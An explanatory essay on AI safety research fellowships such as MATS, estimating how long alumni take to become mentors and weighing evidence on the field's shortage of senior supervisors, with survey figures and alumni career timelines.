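# Turning AI Safety Fellows into Mentors: How Long It Takes and Whether Supply Can Catch Up

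## Fellowships, mentors and research independence

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many newer researchers enter the field through a fellowship, a funded programme, usually about three months long, in which a newcomer (the fellow) does research under an experienced researcher (the mentor). Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the fellowship programme MATS, has written that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out on the way, and that the training often depends on tacit knowledge from scarce mentors.

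Some fellowship alumni go on to lead projects and guide newcomers, so fellowships could in principle add to the supply of mentors. But fellows learn only part of what mentoring requires during a few months under a mentor.

### How a fellowship works

Most of the published data on fellowships come from MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), which operates in Berkeley and London. Applicants choose among streams, each with a research agenda and one or more mentors. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS first screens applicants with written questions and tests. Mentors then rank the applicants they would like to work with, and a matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' own.

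The main MATS programme is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The current cohort, which runs from 28 September to 4 December 2026, is one of the shorter ones. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between. Some mentors give more, and two or three hours a week is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley.

That leaves fellows without their mentor for most of the week, and a research manager fills some of the gap. Research managers are staff who meet most fellows weekly, help when a project stalls, and may also coach fellows on productivity, papers and job applications. They do not usually choose the research topic. According to *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours wrote after talking to Kidd, research managers do not need to be outstanding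 researchers themselves, and research management is a substantial bottleneck in its own right.

Fellows traditionally submit a research plan around the middle of the programme and present their results at the end. They can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months of funded work, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and presentation. About 75% of fellows continue, according to MATS (2026), so most spend well over three months in the programme. The extension makes up roughly 60% of all the time that fellows spend there. MATS expects fellows to work "with high autonomy" during the extension. In a retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, MATS described the period as a bridge to the next career step.

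Other programmes use different formats. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, with three-month projects that typically take 5 to 20 hours a week. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers four months of mentorship from Anthropic researchers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reported that by June 2026 the program had expanded beyond safety to subjects such as reinforcement learning and economics. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* brings fellows to Berkeley for five months and provides weekly mentorship and its own research managers.

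### From assigned work to supervising others

Several different jobs lie between a newcomer and a mentor, and it helps to split them into four stages.

| Stage | What the person decides | What someone else still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Doing assigned work | How to carry out a task | The question, the plan and the verdict on the results |
| Leading one project | Scope, experiments, when to stop | The wider direction, and often the first idea |
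| Setting a research agenda | Which questions deserve years of work | Criticism and funding, but no regular guidance |
| Supervising others | What another person should do next, and whether the work is good | Sometimes the agenda |

Research independence is the ability to choose, scope and finish worthwhile research without regular guidance. A person who leads one project well has part of this ability. The rest is mostly research taste, meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing and when to change course.

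Fellowships mainly give practice in carrying out and leading a project. In one MATS stream, which builds cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In a much larger stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some out for about a week, and whoever pitched the chosen project becomes its primary mentor and main decision-maker on key milestones. Fellows may pitch ideas too, but someone can still finish such a stream as first author of a good paper without ever having had to find a research question alone.

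The later stages call for different talents, and more practice at an earlier stage does not reliably produce them. In a 2024 report for MATS based on 31 anonymous interviews with senior people in the field, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. They are useful early, though some may never lead a team. Connectors produce new agendas, but their work takes a long time to produce results because they learn by arguing with experts who have little time to spare. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work managing people and projects. Several interviewees at growing organisations thought that people with research vision and taste tend to be less willing to compromise. That is an impression from a handful of managers, but it is a reason not to assume that the best agenda-setters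 will make the best supervisors.

Mentors of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort thought that 77% of the fellows they evaluated were capable of publishing at a top conference, 41% of getting hired by a safety team, and 16% of starting their own organisation in the field within the next year. These figures are a rough guide, because they are predictions by the people who trained the fellows. Founding an organisation is a loose stand-in for setting a research agenda, since it also takes money and a taste for administration.

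Researchers can also start supervising before they set their own agenda. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, which is much less than most people would expect of someone founding a research programme. Aryan Bhatt became a mentor by a different route. He worked under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research as an Astra fellow, then joined Redwood, where he now runs a team. Constellation lists him among Astra's current mentors. This is a single case, chosen by Constellation for a page meant to attract applicants, but it shows the whole path from fellow to mentor.

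### Two meanings of "independent"

The word "independent" is ambiguous in this subject. It can mean self-directed, as in "research independence", or without an employer, which is how surveys of alumni tend to use it.

In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered a survey, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29%, about 21 people, were "conducting alignment research independently". Because the other category covered jobs and internships, "independently" is best read as describing employment. It does not show whether those 21 people could choose good research questions unaided, and some may have been between jobs or living on short grants. One respondent called life as an independent researcher "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

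The two meanings of "independent" do not always apply to the same person. Funders told yams and colleagues that they would rather see independent researchers work on a few established directions than on many new agendas. A grant recipient who follows that advice has no employer but is still carrying out somebody else's programme. When the Anthropic Fellows Program launched, Anthropic stated that fellows would not officially be its employees but would work full-time with its researchers on projects that its mentors would lead. By contrast, a salaried scientist at a large company may choose her own questions for years. Counting "independent" alumni as potential mentors would therefore include people who still need guidance and leave out employed researchers who do not.

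### The evidence that supervisors are scarce

The most direct evidence comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS in the last quarter of 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and fewer were about governance.

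Teichman's main finding is that juniors arrive faster than organisations can supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only so many people before the quality of the guidance drops, so an organisation with money to hire may still have nobody to supervise new staff. It therefore hires only people who need very little supervision. Hiring mistakes become more serious, and managers rely on the safest signals they have, which are having worked with the candidate or a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust. Promising newcomers without such connections don't get hired, so they have less chance to gain the experience that would make them easy to hire. Some larger organisations did have the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

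Teichman presents these findings as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. He does not report how many of the 23 interviews supported each point, so a reader cannot tell a near-consensus from a view that a few people held strongly. MATS also has an interest in the findings because it runs a fellowship, and the published version describes fellowships as crucial hiring pipelines and ends with an appeal for donations. Some of what Teichman heard is awkward for MATS, though, including the complaint that three-month projects are often too short to show who can work unsupervised. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 interviews held up, the reply was that MATS had not expressly done so.

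Other sources agree, but they add less evidence than their number suggests. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said their key challenge was finding people who can "own and lead work independently". BlueDot, like MATS, trains newcomers, and its interviewees may overlap with Teichman's. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published material from spring 2026, reaches the same conclusion about senior researchers largely by citing Teichman and BlueDot, so it should not count as a third independent source.

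*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June 2026 and found that 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small and covers only organisations with machine-readable job listings. The scarcity of early-career roles could reflect a shortage of supervisors or a preference for experienced staff.

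Kairos and Constellation, which run talent programmes, argued in 2026 that the field's largest gaps include competent generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff and founders. They were announcing a new residency for generalists, so they too were describing a gap that they proposed to fill. Their view is compatible with a shortage of senior researchers, because a senior researcher who also has to run the office has less time for juniors.

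### Two shortages

"Mentor shortage" can mean that a fellowship lacks mentors for the places it could otherwise offer, or that an employer lacks people to supervise the junior staff it could otherwise hire. Teichman's interviews are mainly evidence about employers.

The best available figures do not show a simple shortage of volunteer mentors for fellowships. For MATS's winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors, and together they expected to take on 223 fellows. MATS planned to accept 80. One reader of the announcement, who had assumed that senior researchers were too busy to volunteer, called the figure "wild".

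However, not everyone who is willing to mentor does it well. A panel of 12 advisers from across the field rated the applicants, and MATS generally accepted those who scored 7 out of 10 or higher, plus some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It chose these cut-offs partly to protect quality and partly to end up with about 80 fellows, so the surplus of 143 places includes both offers that MATS judged too weak and offers it had no room for. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, the less valuable mentors were generally those with very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring. The figures are also two years old and come from one prestigious programme, which may attract volunteers more easily than a newer one.

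Places can also go unfilled for other reasons. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many leave places unfilled. Both claims rest on the reviewer's own unpublished research. If they are true, admission standards limit some programmes at least as much as the supply of mentors does.

Supervising staff is a heavier commitment than mentoring fellows. A fellowship mentor can give an hour or so a week for three months, share the work with a research manager, and stop when the programme ends. A team lead, who supervises employed staff, is responsible for the same people for as long as they stay. A researcher might be willing to mentor a fellow but have no time to supervise staff, which would explain how 87 people could volunteer at MATS while employers reported having nobody to supervise new hires. The two roles also compete for researchers'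 time, because many fellowship mentors work at the organisations that are short of supervisors.

More money for fellowship places would therefore use some of the spare offers of mentorship, but it would also send more juniors towards employers who, by Teichman's account, already turn promising people away. An alumnus who becomes a team lead helps those employers even without mentoring fellows, whereas one who mentors fellows but supervises no staff makes room for more newcomers without helping the employers.

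## Three views on whether alumni can fill the mentor shortage

People in the field disagree about whether enough alumni can become mentors or team leads in time. Some expect fellowships to produce their own next generation of mentors. Others think senior judgement develops too slowly for that and would rather recruit people who already have it. Still others expect AI tools to change the role of mentors before today's fellows are ready to mentor. These positions overlap, and Ryan Kidd of MATS has made points in favour of all three.

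### Growing mentors from within

Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that mentorship is still the main bottleneck in the field. MATS therefore looks for the applicants it can move fastest into leading research or building programmes for others, rather than those who would gain most from the training. People in those roles increase the number of newcomers the field can absorb.

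Haimes asked about people whom the field attracts and then cannot support. Kidd answered that MATS fellows go on to staff other programmes. During MATS or straight after their extension, many have mentored at SPAR or AI Safety Camp, which require less of a mentor. This gives them practice at leading research and supplies the other programmes with mentors.

Kidd said the very best alumni now mentor at MATS or run teams at AI companies, but he does not expect most fellows to follow them. He thinks that a few people account for most of the impact in research, and that choosing the right fellows matters more than training them. His case therefore depends on programmes finding the few fellows who will become mentors, and on those few training enough others.

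Kidd has read widely on how to teach research taste and has found no solid method. He thinks people acquire it mainly by repeatedly forming a hypothesis, testing it, and working out why it held or failed. A fellowship lets them start early, with someone experienced watching.

In a January 2026 interview for Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd described the same shortage from the employers' side. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and the non-profit FAR AI was doubling. Once a team reaches a certain size, its leaders start to ask whether a new hire justifies the extra management, and whether that person could soon do some of the managing. Kidd called the supply of people who can rise quickly to lead research or manage others "the limiting constraint".

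MATS still has more volunteer mentors than it can use. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor in the summer programme and that MATS turned down about 80% of them. He thought at least 100 of those turned down were good enough, and he has been passing the names of such applicants to other programmes for two or three years. So the bottleneck he describes is probably a shortage of supervising staff, or of the very best mentors' time.

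MATS also states this aim in its report on Teichman's interviews with employers, which ends by prioritizing people who can "contribute with increasing autonomy and eventually mentor others".

The argument about speed goes back to at least 2022, when an influential memo opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety, arguing that it would dilute the quality of the field. MATS responded to similar criticism in 2023 in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*. One complaint was that training programmes produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. MATS replied that some alumni create jobs, and that three had already started teams or organisations that took on other people. These included Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

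A reader then asked whether shorter timelines, meaning forecasts that very capable AI will arrive sooner, made MATS less valuable. MATS replied that they made its goals more important. Since summer 2022, it had been trying to "parallelize" the field as far as the available mentors and fellows prudently allowed. It thought careful, sequential research would make more sense with longer timelines, because fast growth has risks. The reasoning seems to be that a field with decades can try one approach at a time and learn from each, while a field with only a few years has to try many at once and so needs more researchers.

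Kidd later argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that grantmakers had held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies had doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

Mentors who learned the job as fellows may also pass on their own mentors' mistakes. MATS wrote in 2023 that the field gets stuck in existing approaches if newcomers all defer to the experts, but fills up with naive and overconfident work if they ignore them. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", which meant learning how their mentors thought and then arguing with it. It also mixed people from different streams in housing and discussion groups.

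### Recruiting people who already have experience

Short timelines can also count against training more newcomers, as *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now* explains. Organisers need time to plan, run, improve and expand a programme. Participants then need time to advance in their careers until they can do useful research, and more time to do it. Five cohorts might produce five times as many researchers as one, but only if there is time to run all five. Becoming a mentor takes even longer than becoming a researcher.

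MATS's argument and this one could both be right, since MATS's is about how to organise research when time is short and this one is about how long it takes to train a researcher. A short deadline is a reason to train many people now if they become useful within two years, but if they need six years, most of the benefit will come too late.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues for more senior recruits and projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that roughly 1,100 to a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI. The two estimates may not cover the same kinds of work, but they suggest that a single year's group of fellows could be about as large as the existing workforce.

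*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says new training programmes would still do good if they aimed at more senior people or filled another gap in hiring. The author does not want existing fellowships to admit fewer juniors, and worries that they already lose good candidates by selecting hastily. She had been in the field for four months when she published the review.

Recruits such as professors and engineering managers are attractive because they already have years of experience, usually including supervising people. They lack knowledge of AI safety, but that may take less time to acquire than judgement.

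Teichman's interviews give this some support in two areas. Building safety methods into an AI company's products takes senior software engineering skills, which people typically develop over years in industry. In governance, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government, much of which people can't learn from reading. Neither finding shows that a senior person from another field will have good taste in AI safety research.

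*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships, the usual way into the field, serve people at the start of their careers but fail those in the middle. It proposes a workshop for mid-career people, then a grant, then help finding co-founders. That route might produce new organisations before it produces mentors, though an organisation with an experienced head could also supervise juniors.

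*New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on conversations with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' professional experience. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career transition they had ever made. Employers also face a trade-off in most kinds of role between experience and commitment to the field's aims, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Several organisations advise experienced people who want to move into the field, but that paper's author knows of nothing that works at the scale of the university groups, which reach many students with very few staff.

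MATS itself wants more senior people. About 10% of its fellows in 2023 were postdoctoral researchers, and it hoped to raise that share. By January 2026 it was considering a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers, Kidd told Cognitive Revolution.

A stricter policy would limit the number of juniors until there were enough people to guide them. One reader of MATS's 2023 post argued that quality suffers partly because inexperienced people rely on one another to learn research when they should be learning from someone experienced. The reader did not call for a limit, but the argument could support one, since with fewer juniors, each could have more of a mentor's time.

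The field would risk turning away some of its future mentors. Some of them could first train elsewhere, through a PhD or an engineering job. Either comes with supervision that AI safety organisations do not have to provide, and leaves the person with a useful career if no post in AI safety ever appears.

### Whether more researchers means faster progress

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, "don't (seem to) stack". He meant that a team four times as large doesn't seem able to finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He observed that people with the skill and vision to make real headway tend to start in a new direction rather than speed up anyone else's work. His doubt applies to experienced recruits as much as to alumni.

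If Soares is right, a field with ten times as many mentors would explore more research directions but wouldn't necessarily finish any of them sooner. The extra directions would still have some value, since one of them might turn out to be quick. But the benefit would grow much more slowly than the number of mentors.

Haimes raised a related worry with Kidd. A friend had told him that the field seemed to be training paralegals when it needed lawyers, meaning that it was producing many people who could help with research and few who could start it. Haimes had also come across one or two MATS alumni with strong technical skills who were weaker at framing a hypothesis rigorously, testing it and analysing the results.

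Kidd thought the comparison was unfair to iterators, who run experiments within an established approach. He thought they need strong research taste because they have to come up with their own hypotheses. He added that the people he knows who set research agendas or run laboratories say they have more ideas than they can carry out, so extra help does speed up their work. Kidd acknowledged that this justifies MATS's approach only if those people are right, and that others think the existing ideas will never work.

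The two men may have different research in mind. *PSA*, a 2026 post by two people who work in AI safety but not on alignment, points out that little of the field's work directly tries to solve alignment for superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Much of the rest aims at it indirectly. The post doesn't say whether this is good or bad. More mentors might speed up experiments on today's models but do very little for the problem that concerns Soares.

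### Preparing for work that AI will change

Training alumni and recruiting outsiders both make most sense if future mentors will do roughly what mentors do now. Kidd doubts that they will. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said that AI coding tools would lower the minimum technical skill that research requires. He thought that amplifiers, who manage researchers and help them work well, would probably be most in demand within a year or two. He urged iterators to learn to manage both people and AI systems. He also said that his forecast depended on how fast he expected AI to progress, and that actual progress could be slower.

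Employers told Teichman something similar about junior staff. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, but no less judgement. Senior engineers got far more out of AI tools because they could recognise and fix bad design in the generated code. Juniors often accepted what the tools gave them, and someone had to rewrite it later.

Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors, who create new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years. A fellowship preparing for Kidd's forecast would teach management, while one preparing for theirs would spend more time on choosing research questions, which is harder to teach. Kidd did see one advantage for younger people, because the best tools are so new that nobody has had long to master them.

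*Building AI Research Fleets* takes the idea much further, describing a laboratory in which every researcher becomes a middle manager. Specialised AI agents review the literature, run experiments and analyse the results, then return to a human researcher for guidance. Almost from the first day, a newcomer would need the skills mentors now use to decide what others should try next and judge whether their results are any good.

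The field may have little choice but to automate safety work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that safety research already gets less attention than work on making AI more capable, that developers will automate the capability work, and that people will find it hard to ensure the safety of superhuman systems without help from AI. But the post rejects the plan of building a very powerful AI and simply asking it to solve alignment, partly because people would need a way to know whether they could trust it.

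Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that most of the field's resources now go into some version of a strategy to build an AI system that can speed up alignment research more than capability research. He concluded that research that would take people decades is still worth starting today, because AI might later finish it much faster. On that view, a mentor who prepares a promising direction for AI to take over does valuable work even if no human student ever completes it.

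AI agents could ease the mentor shortage or make it worse. If they do the work that employers now give to juniors, employers will need fewer juniors and therefore fewer supervisors. But juniors build their judgement by doing that work, so the field could also have fewer people learning how to supervise.

### The four points in dispute

The disagreement about supply is over four quantities. Training lag is the time from starting a fellowship to first mentoring others. Conversion share is the fraction of fellows who later become mentors. Mentor load is the number of people one mentor supervises over a stated period. The time available is how long the field has before AI transforms research or it is too late for new mentors to help. Soares's doubt is separate because it would remain even if mentors became plentiful.

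| Point in dispute | If fellowships can grow their own mentors | If the field should recruit experienced people | If AI will change the job first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lag | A few years at most | Long for fellows, much shorter for experienced recruits | Longer than AI takes to change research work |
| Conversion share | High enough for each mentor to produce more than one successor | Too low for alumni to close the gap | Less important than how many alumni can direct both people and AI |
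| Mentor load | Several fellows at a time without a loss of quality | Low, so that more juniors means worse guidance | Very different from today, because AI does some of the work or some of the teaching |
| Time available | Enough for at least one generation of fellows to become mentors | Too little for most fellows to mature, but enough for recruits to settle in | Short before the work changes, with enough left afterwards for human judgement to matter |

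The answers depend on one another. It matters less that few fellows become mentors if each mentor guides many fellows over a career, and slow training matters less if very capable AI is far off. Kidd advised listeners to Haimes's podcast who could not be useful by 2027 to plan for later dates, citing a median forecast of 2033 for artificial general intelligence. That would leave time for a PhD. MATS's 2023 argument for parallel growth holds only for a narrower range of timelines, because trainees need enough time to become useful, but with too much time the field could grow slowly instead.

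## How long it takes a trainee to lead research

Training time depends on how much a person must learn before they can usefully guide someone else. A full-time beginner can learn to run a sound experiment in weeks, but learning to choose a question worth a year of work takes much longer.

### Skills that form at different speeds

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, which describes that cohort's streams. In advice for beginners that he wrote mostly in September 2025, he sorts research skills by how quickly a researcher learns whether a decision was right.

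| Skill | What it involves | Wait for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Planning, coding and debugging a test | Minutes to hours |
| Interpreting results | Reading one result correctly, then judging whether several results support the conclusion | Hours to days, but weeks for subtle errors |
| Scoping a project | Choosing the next experiment, spotting a weak idea early, changing direction | Weeks |
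| Choosing a problem | Coming up with ideas worth pursuing | Months |

These are waits for one round of feedback, and mastering a skill takes many rounds. A beginner can get through dozens of rounds of debugging in a week, but may learn how only one or two research ideas turned out during an entire fellowship.

Nanda suggests that beginners spend no more than a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop each project at the end of its sprint unless it is going very well. Someone who followed this schedule full-time would be attempting longer projects after about two months.

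Nanda gives no data on how many people manage to follow these recommendations. He also thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because experiments are quick, computing costs are modest and there are plenty of teaching materials. By contrast, someone working on AI policy may wait a year or more to learn whether a proposal had any effect.

Nanda reports that fellows who are completely new to interpretability can often publish at a top conference within a few months of joining him. They don't need much research taste because their mentor supplies it. Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" on the hardest skill by taking a well-defined problem from a mentor or extending an existing paper. Arthur Conmy, who runs another MATS stream, warns applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast.

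### Why research taste takes longest

Nanda thinks talent matters for research taste, but that people mostly learn it. He compares this to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and improves as it sees more examples. A researcher gets very few examples of the largest decisions, because months can pass before anyone knows whether a project was a good idea.

Suppose a researcher works on one question at a time and needs six months to learn whether each was a good choice. In five years, they learn how ten choices turned out. A researcher who runs one small experiment every working day sees more than a thousand results in the same time.

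Short sprints help, since ten two-week sprints fit into five months. But two weeks is usually only long enough to show whether an idea has early promise, and rarely long enough to show whether the answer would have mattered to anyone.

A mentor can help a fellow learn faster by giving feedback long before the results come in. Nanda advises fellows to write down what they expect their mentor to say before each meeting, and to ask about every answer that surprises them. They can also score a list of project ideas out of ten and compare their scores with the mentor's. A fellow who made five predictions a week would have 50 comparisons by the end of a ten-week programme, but perhaps only one finished project.

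This way, the fellow learns to predict the mentor, who may be wrong. Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor taste. Fellows can also practice on published papers by stopping after the introduction and guessing the methods and results, but journals and conferences mostly publish projects that worked. Eventually, researchers have to pursue their own ideas and wait for the results.

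Trainees tend to become confident before they develop good judgement. Nanda often mentors people who start out far too attached to flawed ideas, and he finds it helps them to see a few of those ideas fail. So a fellow feeling ready to set a direction for others is weak evidence that they are.

Better AI tools have probably helped trainees learn the quicker lessons faster. Nanda noticed a striking improvement in his fellows over about six months and credits much of it to better language models for coding. The tools help less with the slower lessons, at least while it still takes months to tell whether a project was worthwhile.

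Nanda thinks research taste from one field often transfers poorly to another and can bring habits that get in the way. He expects experienced researchers who move into interpretability to relearn some of their instincts, though he hopes they will learn faster than beginners.

A mentor doesn't need mature taste to be useful. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. Mentors point fellows to earlier work, look for holes in their results, press them to abandon failing projects and give them somebody to report to. Someone a year or two ahead can do much of this. Nanda tells newcomers to approach researchers who are first authors on papers, including people who recently did good work at MATS, because famous researchers rarely have time.

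A recent fellow could learn to help a beginner finish a project long before learning to devise a good one. Programmes can therefore take on junior mentors sooner if they let them borrow ideas from someone more senior than if they expect each mentor to bring a research agenda.

### What programmes reveal about the lag

MATS expects fellows to become more independent during the main programme, but its experience suggests that 10 to 12 weeks is too short for them to make much progress. Fellows told MATS in 2024 that at the end of the ten-week main programme they had only just built momentum and were far from publishable results. MATS has since lengthened the extension that follows, which lasted four months that year.

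Fifty fellows applied for the 2024 extension and MATS accepted 36. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, usually from a grantmaker. Acceptance therefore showed that a mentor and a funder thought the work should continue, but not that the fellow could have chosen the work alone. The same is true of recent cohorts, in which MATS has accepted roughly 80% of applicants.

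About 75% of the 2024 group published their research in some form, such as a paper, blog post or codebase. MATS also reports that 57% had a paper accepted after peer review, but it describes this as a share of those who published in one place and of the whole group in another. If the first description is right, about 43% of the whole group had a paper accepted.

Mentors usually met fellows less often during the extension, so fellows relied more on research managers. Some fellows needed very little help from the managers, while others who had never been managed weren't sure how to use it. When fellows compared their output with their original goals, equal shares said they had fallen short of them, met them and exceeded them. So the extension gave fellows practice at leading a project with less direction, though someone was still checking on most of them.

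MATS followed up about five months after the extension, nearly a year after these fellows had started the main programme. Of the 18 who replied, about six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs and three had no job. "Independent" again describes their employment, not their research ability. One fellow had co-founded Decode Research. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and then done so.

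Eighteen people are too few for precise percentages, and those who were doing well may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the replies don't suggest a year is normally enough to become a team lead. Most of the 16 fellows who answered an earlier survey worried about their technical readiness, and they mentioned top companies asking for three to five years of engineering experience. After an extension, fellows still lack some things they can only get from a job.

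Part of the delay also comes from the time others need to recognise a fellow's ability. A fellow might be able to work alone by the end of a programme before anyone else can tell. Employers in Teichman's interviews for MATS implied this when they complained that three-month projects are often too short.

Employers suggested observing candidates for longer in realistic conditions. They also wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence, because ordinary academic references praise almost everyone. Some asked for four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would reduce research output. A month could show whether someone works well in a particular team, but it is too short to show much about how well they choose problems.

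### From fellow to mentor in five careers

No programme publishes when each of its alumni first mentored someone, but we can work out a range for a few well-known alumni. MATS gives their cohorts and later jobs in short biographies. None of the five people below appears on its final list of mentors for winter 2023–24 (MATS, 2023), but all five appear on the list it displayed with its research tracks for summer 2025. Unless they mentored there before winter 2023–24, four of them probably started mentoring there between summer 2024 and summer 2025. For the fifth, Alex Cloud, we know the exact cohort.

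| Alumnus | Fellowship | Earlier research experience | First known lead role | First mentoring at MATS | Time from fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina Panickssery | Summer 2023 | Not stated | Not stated; joined Anthropic as a research scientist | Summer 2024 to summer 2025 | 1 to 2 years |
| Alex Cloud | Summer 2024 | Not stated | Co-mentor of a MATS stream | Start of winter 2024–25 | About 6 months |
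| Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022–23 | PhD in machine learning and independent alignment research | Head of Apollo Research, which MATS alumni had started by 2023 | Summer 2024 to summer 2025 | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022–23, then the extension | Not stated | Executive director of Timaeus, start date not stated | Summer 2024 to summer 2025 | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Thomas Larsen | Summer 2022, then winter 2023 | Not stated | Founder of the Center for AI Policy, start date not stated | Summer 2024 to summer 2025 | 2 to 3 years |

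The last column covers mentoring at MATS only. Panickssery has also mentored at SPAR, and if she mentored there first, her training lag was shorter than the one in the table.

Cloud's is the fastest case, based on dates from his mentor, Alex Turner. Turner supervised him in summer 2024 and made him co-mentor of the same stream from the start of the next programme. Alex Infanger, a fellow in that stream, credits Cloud with teaching him to design and run experiments efficiently and to write well, so the role involved real mentoring. But Cloud joined a stream that already had an agenda and an experienced mentor, who met each fellow for 45 minutes every week.

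Hobbhahn's path shows that a fellow can lead an organisation before mentoring other fellows. He finished his fellowship in early 2023 and was running Apollo within the year, but he probably didn't mentor at MATS until at least a year later. By then he had supervised staff, and he already had a PhD when he started the fellowship. He also gained colleagues at MATS, which he credits with letting Apollo's founders get to know one another and see each other's work.

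Hoogland took more steps, according to his biography. During his fellowship and extension he became interested in how AI systems develop as they train. He then helped organise two conferences that led to a research agenda, and he now directs Timaeus, which works on that agenda. Of the five, he is the clearest example of a fellow who moved from somebody else's stream to a programme of his own, but the fellowship alone was not enough for him to do so.

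Larsen worked under two mentors in two cohorts, wrote an overview of approaches to AI safety, and continued his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before founding an advocacy organisation. His lag of two to three years includes a career change from research to policy.

The order varied widely among other alumni. Lisa Thiergart, another of Turner's former fellows, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute after the winter 2022–23 programme. Joseph Bloom was a fellow in winter 2023–24, has since mentored at LASR, a different programme, and now heads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Johannes Treutlein was a fellow in summer 2022, then started a PhD, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background, tested GPT-4 as a contractor before its release and then co-founded a company, according to MATS's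 *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*.

### Why the visible careers are the quick ones

MATS featured most of these people on pages that advertise its programme because they had succeeded. It has not been running long enough to have many alumni who took five years to become mentors, though such people would also count as successes.

Measuring too early can make the average lag look much shorter than it is. Suppose ten fellows from one cohort will eventually become mentors, five after two years and five after five years. Their average lag is three and a half years, but anyone who checks after three years will find only the first five and conclude that two years is typical.

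Growth makes this worse, because a growing programme has many recent alumni and few old ones. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it invited applications for summer 2026, and that cohort was to add another 120. An alumnus of summer 2024 could be on a summer 2026 mentor list only if they became a mentor within two years, so those who need longer would not appear yet.

Publication records show the same pattern on a shorter timescale. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and an analysis of 106 replies breaks down their papers by cohort. Of the ten respondents who had most recently taken part in the winter 2023–24 programme or its extension, seven had since had a paper at a top conference, compared with 10 of 23 from summer 2024, 9 of 30 from winter 2024–25 and 6 of 33 from summer 2025. The newest fellows had had less time to publish. The summer 2023 group is an exception,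 as only 3 of its 10 respondents had such a paper. Alumni who were doing well were also more likely to answer the survey.

If a conference paper can take more than a year to appear, a mentoring role that depends on having several will take longer still.

The early alumni may also have had unusual opportunities. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his rapid rise was mostly luck, because people who enter a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of the most experienced in it. The fellows of 2022 entered a much smaller field than those of 2026, so someone with two years' experience may stand out less today, though a larger field also has more teams to lead.

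Other errors could instead make the lag look longer than it is. The summer 2025 list shows only that someone was mentoring by then, so the true lag could be close to the lower end of each range. Biographies also rarely mention the early mentoring at less demanding programmes that Kidd described.

### How far academia is a guide

Universities have much more experience than AI safety fellowships in turning students into supervisors, and they take longer to do it. In the US National Science Foundation's annual survey of new doctorate recipients, the median time to a research doctorate is a little under six years from the start of the doctoral programme, or a little over seven from the start of graduate school. Recipients are typically about 31.

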